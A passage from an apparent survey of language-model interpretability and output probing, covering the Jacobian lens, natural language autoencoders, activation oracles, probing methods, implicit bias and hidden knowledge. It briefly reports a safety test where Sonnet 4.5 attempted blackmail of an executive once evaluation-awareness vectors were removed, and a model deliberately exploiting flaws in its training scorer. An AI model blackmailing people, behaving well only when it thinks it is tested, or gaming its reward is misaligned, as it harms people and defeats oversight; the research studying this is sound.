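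Several lookups can also use the same J-lens vector. After the researchers replaced the vector for France with the one for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent in response to questions about France. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the same type of swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens, especially numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that don't match the number words.

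### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tried emptying the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words already among the model's ten most probable outputs, so that they would not just be deleting the answer.

With the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step recall fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judgments of sentiment and grammar, and finding an answer in a passage. It fell much more on trivia questions without answer options, translation, summaries and poems, where Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5. So the model could still recognise facts in a list when it had become worse at producing them, which fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding that different question formats depend on partly different components.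 Performance on school maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

Some information reaches the output by more than one route. Given a Spanish passage, the model normally identified the language as Spanish and named García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. After a swap from Spanish to French, it answered "French" and "Victor Hugo", but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

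In another test, the model continued text with lines of about 46 characters and broke the lines in the right places, although the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when a question required the count. The model must have kept the line length in another form, and a researcher who relied on the lens would have missed it.

### Limits of the lens, and a replication

The lens can name a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and the list doesn't show that they belong together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the first problem by deriving a direction from the text of a candidate phrase and comparing that direction with the activation.

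In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or their representations are too far from the output for an average Jacobian to translate. Even in the middle layers, they could not make sense of the top words at some positions.

The invited reviewer, working with two students, built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, from only 25 passages. Their results were mixed:

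- Experiments on concepts shared between languages and on misspelled words worked, both for reading the concept and for changing the output.
- Swapping the item that the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction.
- Swapping the intermediate concept in two-step recall also had an effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. The reviewer suspects that the facts were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris already linked by a simple direction.
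- The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The reviewer still found the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results persuasive, and accepted that the Jacobian lens reads it better than the logit lens. But the Jacobian lens only approximates that store. It will miss some concepts and show others that play no role, so the reviewer recommended it for suggesting hypotheses but was less confident in it for confirming them. The paper's title compares the store to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information consciously available in the brain, and the reviewer took no firm position on that comparison.

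The reviewer was also cautious about experiments in which the model writes a long answer. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive but did not try to in any of 180 runs. With the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" removed, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test helped restrain the model. However, removing those vectors may just stop the model from writing that it is in a test, and what it writes affects what it does next.

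### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words can't express a sentence such as "the user is probably not a native English speaker". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to communicate an activation in ordinary prose. Both start as copies of the model under study:

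1. The verbaliser receives a prompt with the activation vector h in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and produces a vector ĥ. It is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear map.
3. Training adjusts both to make the squared distance |h − ĥ|² as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to a good reconstruction.

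The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This objective doesn't require readable prose, so the two models could develop a private code, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. The fraction of variance explained was 0.3 to 0.4 after this step alone, and joint training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning.

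To check whether a description captured something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They scaled the difference between the two resulting vectors to a chosen strength and added it to the model's activation.

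This worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were clumsy. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so adding the vector might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although neither word names a number.

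### Invented details

The verbaliser often produces false statements about the text the model was processing. For example, it described a passage on Korean historical records as mentioning a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

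Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction is the wrong test of whether a description is true. A description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without describing it correctly. For example, if the verbaliser named the same king for every text about Korean court records, the reconstructor could learn to turn his name into the right vector, even if none of the texts mentioned him.

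A high score for a whole description is weak evidence that any one sentence in it is true. Deleting statements one at a time gives a partial check. On average, removing a true statement worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the differences were too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also assesses each claim separately, both for whether it is true of the activation and for whether it is grounded in it.

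The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each activation then takes several hundred tokens, so researchers have to choose which positions to examine.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on various tasks and found that, in tests, they matched or beat other interpretability methods at finding hidden behaviour. But an oracle can also use the question itself to guess the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10 per cent.

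Even a correct answer may reveal little about the model under study, because an oracle, like any very powerful classifier, may compute the answer itself. For example, if an oracle reads the vector at "Jordan" and outputs "basketball", the vector may have encoded basketball, or it may have encoded only the name. The name is enough for any language model that has learned about Jordan to supply the association itself.

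Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this objection in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), first published in 2025, before natural language autoencoders appeared. They asked models for facts such as which sport an athlete plays or which currency a country uses. A version of Llama 3.1 8B finetuned to read activations got 64 per cent right on average, as did the ordinary model when given the prompt and the question but no activations. They then trained another model to recover the prompt from the activations. On most tasks, answering from the recovered text worked about as well as reading the activations.

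Next, the researchers gave the two models different knowledge by finetuning the model under study on invented people, then asked the reader about those people. When the people's attributes fitted their names, the reader identified 72 per cent of the countries of origin. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, it identified 3 per cent, and its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the model under study had learned. With made-up names and countries, it identified none.

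These failures are harder to interpret because the activations may have contained little information about the answers. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear classifier scored only 18 to 38 per cent on new people. The text-only comparison holds whether or not the activations contained the answers, and it shows that the earlier benchmarks could not distinguish reading the activations from guessing.

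Activation oracles have the same problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracle's own knowledge dominated its answers in tests on topics that Chinese models censor. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post, the oracle answered even more readily when it received no activations. Oracles did better at detecting slight changes to the activations before they showed in the text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training and built a broader set of tests, but they describe the gains in ability as marginal. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports a different failure, in which finetuned oracles could not name a concept that a linear classifier could still find inside them.

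This objection applies less to the Jacobian lens, which has no second model with knowledge of its own. One way to address it for methods that use a second model is to test them on something that the model being studied has learned but avoids stating. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with twelve copies of four models, with each copy finetuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalisers had been trained only on the original models, yet they stated the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. Since the copies avoid saying the word, the verbalisers are unlikely to have copied it from the text, though they might sometimes have guessed it from the hints.

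Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of each finetuned copy and put the difference into words (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Subtraction removes much of what the two models represent in the same way, including information about the text. The method recovered the secret word for most of the copies.

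A result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is harder to interpret. Their verbaliser helped an automated investigator discover that a model was deliberately exploiting flaws in the system that had scored it during training. The verbaliser's training text never mentioned those flaws, but the verbaliser had started as a copy of the model under investigation. Its weights therefore already contained knowledge of the flaws, so some of the answer could have come from the verbaliser itself rather than from the activations.

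*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes tests based on information that a model probably uses but can't or won't state, such as the native language of someone writing in English. The essays for this test come from writers with nine native languages. A simple text classifier might also guess some of these languages from typical mistakes, so a good score would still need to be compared with Garg's text-only floor.

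## Measuring associations from a model's outputs

Only people who can run a model themselves, or who work for its developer, can read its activations. Everyone else has to rely on what the model writes and, if the provider reveals them, its output probabilities. Output probing means using only these outputs to infer what a model has learned. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024), a survey of over 250 studies, describes this kind of research as treating the model as a function that takes in text and returns probabilities over possible output text.

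Researchers mainly use six methods, which need different amounts of access:

| Method | What the provider must allow | Main distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | probabilities for the candidate words | wording; correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Asking an open question many times | text answers, ideally with known sampling settings | sampling settings; refusals; marking errors |
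| Multiple choice | text answers, or probabilities for the options | position of the options; lucky guesses |
| True-or-false statements | text answers, or probabilities for "true" and "false" | a general lean towards one answer |
| Sets of paraphrases | the same as for the original question, with more queries | paraphrases that change the meaning |
| Matched prompts that differ in one word | probabilities, or many text answers | a poor choice of baseline |

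Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can affect all six. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had no post-training, produced completions that clearly favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

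### Completing a sentence

The best-known early test of this kind is LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They turned triplets into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates.

The best of the six models tested was BERT-large, a Google model that fills in missing words and has 340 million weights. It correctly completed 32.3 per cent of 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 per cent, so the overall score is only modest evidence that BERT had linked answers to particular subjects. The evidence is much stronger for relations that pair each subject with a different object, such as countries and capitals.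 BERT scored 74.5 per cent on those, compared with 1.8 per cent for the most common answer.

Some of the errors came from marking that required an exact match. For what an English bulldog is a subclass of, BERT ranked "dogs" first and the expected answer, "dog", third. For the politician Gordon Scholes's party, it predicted "Labour" instead of "Labor". Petroni and colleagues also left out every answer longer than one token. A model can score longer answers by multiplying probabilities, so that P("New York") is P("New") times P("York") after "New", but this tends to favor short answers.

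Each relation had a single handwritten template, and other templates sometimes worked better. Petroni and colleagues therefore called their scores a lower bound on what the models know. They compared the problem to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing when a user searches for "is-working-for". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes later work that raised BERT's scores significantly by using a variety of prompts.

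The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) warns that an optimised prompt may fit the benchmark's typical answers. For example, a prompt tuned on footballers' positions might make "midfielder" more likely for every player. The review also reports that BERT could produce some correct answers from superficial cues in the wording. A LAMA score is therefore a lower bound on how many correct answers a model can produce, but the model may have linked fewer of them to the right subject.

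Small additions to a prompt can also lower the score. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added a "not" to each LAMA sentence, or put a wrong answer in front of it, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to the 2021 review, such changes made BERT's accuracy drop sharply.

### Sampling an answer many times

If the provider hides the probabilities, an experimenter can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, in a new conversation each time, and counting the answers. An answer with probability p appears about np times in n independent samples, and the standard error of the estimated probability is √(p(1 − p)/n). If an answer appears in 200 of 1,000 samples, its estimated probability is 20 per cent, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

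If the answer never appears, its probability may still not be zero. The chance of missing it 1,000 times in a row is (1 − p)^1000. For an answer with a probability of 0.1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent, so missing it would be unremarkable. To find the largest probability that is still plausible at the 95 per cent confidence level, set the chance of missing it to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

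The answer's probability is therefore at most about 0.3 per cent. This limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of samples, so lowering it to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 samples.

The limit applies only to the exact prompt. Jang and colleagues' small model almost always gave the right capital when prompted with the original sentence, but never did when the prompt was in list format. A thousand more samples in the list format would not have revealed that the model could give the right answer to the original sentence.

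The limit also depends on the sampling settings. Sampling divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. If the logit for "basketball" is 3 higher than the logit for "baseball", "basketball" is about 20 times as probable at a temperature of 1 and about 400 times as probable at 0.5. Many programs also sample only from the few most probable tokens, so an answer outside that group can never appear.

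The measured rate of stereotyped answers depends on whether refusals are included in the total. If a model refuses 200 of 1,000 questions and gives a stereotyped answer to 480 of the other 800, the rate is 48 per cent of all questions but 60 per cent of those it answered. A report needs to give both figures or say which it uses.

### Offering the model a choice

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of "dog" and "dogs", but a model may favour an option because of its position. With two options, an experimenter can correct for this by asking the question in both orders. Let a be the model's preference for "basketball" over "baseball", measured as the logarithm of the odds, and let b be its preference for whichever option comes first. If the two simply add up, the log-odds of "basketball" are

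a + b when it comes first, and a − b when it comes second.

The average of the log-odds from the two orders is a. If, for example, a = 0.5 and b = 1, the model chooses basketball 82 per cent of the time in one order and 38 per cent in the other. The average log-odds of 0.5 correspond to 62 per cent. Anyone who tried only one order would get the size of the preference wrong, and possibly its direction.

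True-or-false questions have a similar weakness, because a model may lean towards one answer whatever the statement. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, for example, answered "False" to almost every negated statement. A model that always answers "False" scores 50 per cent on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true statements and on false ones, even if most of the statements are false.

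Neither correction makes the formats interchangeable. Elhelo and colleagues found that facts often appeared in one format much later in training than in another, so a multiple-choice score cannot replace a score on open questions.

### How much one word changes the odds

To measure a statistical association, such as the one between "nurse" and "she", researchers compare prompts that differ in one word. The following numbers are invented:

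| Prompt | P("she") | P("he") | Odds of "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| The person said that | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| The engineer said that | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Replacing "person" with "nurse" multiplies the odds by 3/0.5 = 6. The log-odds shift is

ln(0.60/0.20) − ln(0.25/0.50) = ln 6 ≈ 1.79

Logarithms are convenient because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so ln(P("she")/P("he")) is the difference between the two logits. The shift is the change in that difference, and it leaves out the probability of all other next words, such as "the".

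"The person said that" is the baseline, needed because this model gives "he" a higher probability than "she" even for an unspecified person. Compared with the baseline, "engineer" only halves the odds of "she", a log-odds shift of −0.69, while "nurse" multiplies them by six. Without the baseline, the model would appear to link engineers with men (odds of 4 to 1) more strongly than nurses with women (3 to 1).

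Choosing a baseline takes some judgment. Another baseline, such as "The worker said that", might give different odds and therefore a different shift for "nurse". Comparing "nurse" directly with "engineer" avoids this choice and gives ln 12, or 2.48, but does not show how much each word contributes.

### Measuring a probability is different from asking about it

Another method is to ask the model which word is more likely. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared this method with measuring the probabilities directly. They tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

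In one task, Hu and Levy measured the probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large". They then put the same words inside a question about which word was most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give "wings" the same probability both times. Other tasks compared plausible sentences with implausible ones ("The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview") and grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. When a question listed two options, Hu and Levy tried both orders.

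Direct measurement was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model. The two methods agreed less the further a task was from predicting the next word. The models also judged grammar better when they were given both sentences together than one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that a model that wrongly answers a question about language may still have the relevant pattern but be unable to report it.

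All six models date from 2022 or earlier, and none of the tests included worked examples in the prompt. Newer assistants have had much more training in answering questions, so the gap may well be smaller for simple judgments of grammar. There is still reason to expect a gap, because the question is a different prompt and next-token training doesn't require the model's answer to match the probabilities it gives the original sentence.

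Checking this on commercial models is difficult. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities. OpenAI also stopped letting users get the probability of any token they chose from a version of GPT-3.5.

### Choices that differ from stated views

The difference between what a model says about its associations and what measurements show is particularly important for social stereotypes, because developers train their models not to express them. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with tests that GPT-4 passes easily. On one benchmark of ambiguous questions about people, the model correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

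They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Their version gives a model a shuffled list of words and tells it to write one of two names or group labels after each. For example, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after each of fourteen school subjects. It gave "girl" to seven, of which five were arts or humanities, and "boy" to seven, of which five were sciences or mathematics. The bias score is

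bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

where the two fractions are the shares of each group's words that fit the stereotype. A score of 1 means that every word does, and 0 means no overall tendency. In another example, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes with 33,600 different prompts. They found biased associations for 19 of the stereotypes, and the bias was strongest for race. The models never refused the word task.

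These scores show the direction of an association more reliably than its strength. A model that always writes the more probable label will score 1 even if "white" is only slightly more probable than the other label for every pleasant word and slightly less probable for every unpleasant one. The sixteen pairings are also not independent, because the model's input includes its earlier pairings when it writes the next. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing the scores with human results, which are based on reaction times.

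In a second test, the models had to make decisions. In one version, the model wrote profiles of a couple, Julia and Ben, then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The choices again followed the stereotype for 19 of the 21 topics, although less strongly, and the models refused about 20 per cent of these requests.

GPT-4 was much less biased when it answered yes-or-no questions about one person at a time than when it compared two people, but it was still not neutral. It agreed to 59 per cent of unfavourable assignments for people from the advantaged group and 85 per cent for people from the marginalised group.

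GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. Each increase of 1 in the bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, so the word list GPT-4 had just written may have partly shaped its decisions. They acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word test, which may make the link look stronger than it would be in ordinary use.

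### Reasoning before answering

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast between stated views and indirect tests in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. But many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test with and without reasoning, using fifteen stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. They ran each test 50 times.

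| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the researchers only switched a setting. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference. Claude's bias fell by more than two-thirds, which shows that one model can have very different scores depending on its settings. Llama has no such setting, and telling it to think step by step had no effect.

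Reasoning weakened social stereotypes but not the other associations that Apsel and Jones tested. These involved words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear near bad things, such as "cause", or good things, such as "restore". The reduction for social stereotypes was largest for race and guilt and close to zero for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many other meanings. These results suggest that some models detect a sensitive topic while reasoning and adjust their answers, although the experiment did not test that directly.

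### Judging speakers by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used matched prompts to study race without mentioning it. They paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a translation into Standardized American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probabilities that language models assigned to adjectives.

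The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), defines the association between an adjective x and the dialect as

q(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ln [ P(x | African American version i) / P(x | Standardized version i) ]

A positive score means the dialect makes the adjective more likely. Each text has its own baseline, so an adjective does not get a high score just for being common. Small changes in wording can have unpredictable effects, so the researchers averaged the scores over several prompts.

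"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the prompt named Black people, the five adjectives GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt instead quoted a speaker of African American English without mentioning race, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

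The researchers also gave the models imaginary trials in which the only evidence was one of the tweets. They adjusted each verdict's probability for how likely that verdict was without any tweet, then counted the verdict with the higher adjusted probability.

| Outcome | African American English | Standardized American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
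| Death sentence for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These percentages show that dialect alone can change a decision, but they do not predict how a model would decide a real case, because the tweets had nothing to do with any crime. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

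Post-training appeared to change stated views much more than these associations. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for Black people rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. The models may also differ in other ways, so feedback is a likely explanation but not the only possible one.

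In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same tweet pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers also compared the probabilities of the possible ratings, which can differ even when the final ratings are identical.

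The bias was larger when a model saw both versions side by side than when it rated them separately, as Bai and colleagues had found for decisions about people. But in an additional test, this pattern was not consistent across all the Llama variants. Training Llama to give both versions the same ratings reduced the bias for several traits when it rated tweets separately, but did not consistently reduce it in side-by-side comparisons.

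Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling the dialect made the bias worse. They present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found more positive associations when they mentioned race openly. But Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues both showed the dialect and named it. A model could easily describe Black people favourably and still rate a tweet lower when a label draws attention to its dialect.

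### From one prompt to a general tendency

One pair of prompts measures an association in only one sentence. To find out whether it holds more widely, researchers repeat the comparison in other sentences, each with its own baseline. Suppose that replacing "person" with "nurse" in five different sentences shifts the log-odds of "she" by 1.8, 1.5, 1.3, 0.4 and 2.0 (these numbers are also invented). The average shift is 1.4, which multiplies the odds by about four.

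These results would establish a disposition: in these sentences and at these settings, mentioning a nurse makes the model favour "she" more than mentioning a person does. They would also show the typical size of this effect and how much it varies. The sentence with a shift of 0.4 is worth examining because something in it may be weakening the association. These findings don't require access to the model's internals and would hold whatever mechanism produced the shifts.

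To find out whether the association also affects job references, stories or text in French, the experimenter would have to sample prompts from those uses rather than test five similar sentences. Hofmann and colleagues similarly added tweets by different people on different topics to their translated pairs. The translated pairs isolate the effect of dialect, while the unpaired tweets are closer to what an employer's screening software would process, since applicants differ in what they write about as well as how they write. The two sets gave broadly consistent results.

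## Facts a model holds but does not state

A wrong answer does not show whether a model never learned a fact or learned it but failed to retrieve it. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by comparing a model's outputs with its activations, and by testing the same fact under conditions that make it easier or harder to recall.

### Scoring right answers against wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, say that a model has hidden knowledge if its internal states rank correct answers above incorrect ones better than its outputs do. For a given question, they pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculate

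K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The scores can come from the outputs or from the activations, so the two are directly comparable. Suppose the question is where Marie Curie was born, and there are two correct and three incorrect answers (the scores are invented):

| Answer | Correct? | Score from outputs | Score from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | no | 0.40 | 0.80 |
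| Warsaw | yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Kraków | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The city of Warsaw | yes | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Vienna | no | 0.02 | 0.10 |

This gives six pairs. Based on the outputs, "Warsaw" scores higher than Kraków and Vienna, and "the city of Warsaw" scores higher than only Vienna, so K is 3/6, or 0.5. Based on the activations, the correct answer scores higher in every pair except "the city of Warsaw" against Paris, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. The relative gap is 0.33/0.5, or 67 per cent.

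Gekhman and colleagues measured K for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They scored every answer in three ways that use only outputs: the model's probability of generating it, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of generating "True" when prompted to judge whether it is correct. The internal score came from a linear classifier applied to the model's activations as it processed the question and answer together.

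The classifier beat the best output score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. Among the output scores, the probability of "True" always did best, so just asking a model to check an answer can reveal some facts it rarely writes.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The probability of writing each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the classifier ranked all eight.

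In 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples. In some of these cases, the model may have written the answer in another form, as it did with "Volvo" for "Volvo Buses". Under stricter conditions, which excluded any question with a correct sample, the figure was 7.2 per cent. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56 per cent of the questions, so the classifier identified the right answer in roughly one in eight of those. Luck could explain some of these successes if the classifier had few wrong answers to choose from. The Volvo question had only four, though questions about spouses or authors probably have many more.

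Hidden knowledge of this kind limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Taking the model's most probable word at each step gave the correct answer 21.2 per cent of the time on average, and letting the classifier choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 per cent. The classifier would have reached 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### Does the classifier supply the knowledge?

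A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it might learn facts that the language model doesn't hold. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on about 2,000 questions that excluded the test facts, so it could not have learned who married whom from them. They mostly used questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired its right answer with a wrong one. The classifier could still have learned general patterns, such as which record labels are common. It was also trained to judge answers, and the model's outputs were used without such training.

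*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compared direct questioning with linear classifiers in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using yes-or-no questions, science exam questions and true or false claims. The classifiers were more accurate in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points.

Much of this advantage came from better calibration. When a well-calibrated system gives answers a probability of 70 per cent, for example, about 70 per cent of them are right. The models' outputs were often confident and wrong where the classifier was unsure. It was rare for the classifier to be confidently right when the output was confidently wrong, except on the true or false claims. The outputs scored only 50 to 51 per cent on those claims, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed the results.

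They also finetuned GPT-2 XL on labelled questions and answers, then asked it directly. The finetuned model's outputs beat the classifier by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on the claims, but trailed it by 1.7 points on the yes-or-no questions. Combining the original model's outputs with the classifier improved on the classifier alone in four of the six cases, so those outputs contained information the classifier missed.

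Better calibration cannot explain the gap in K, because K depends only on the order of the answers to one question, and making all the scores more or less confident leaves that order unchanged. A general lean towards "True" also cancels out if it affects every answer equally. A stronger objection is that the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the outputs were not. The finetuned GPT-2 XL suggests a way to test this, which is to train the outputs on the same examples. If the gap then closed, the facts would still have been in the model, but hidden only when it was questioned without that training.

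### Ten questions about each fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem without examining activations, which made it possible to test commercial models. It distinguishes encoding, tested by having a model reproduce a fact in its original context, from recall, tested with questions that lack this context. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each.

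One fact is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The ten questions are:

- **Two tests of encoding.** The model either continues the Wikipedia passage from just before Paterson's name, or reads the passage without its last sentence and answers a question about who the bassist was.
- **Four tests of recall.** Two direct questions, in different wordings, ask for the bassist. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the others.
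- **Four tests of recognition.** These are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models each question eight times. A model passed a question if more than half of its answers were right, leaving out any that were not clearly right or wrong. They counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding tests, and as known if it passed all four recall tests. They ran the recall tests both with and without thinking (written reasoning before the answer).

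These are the results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
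| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

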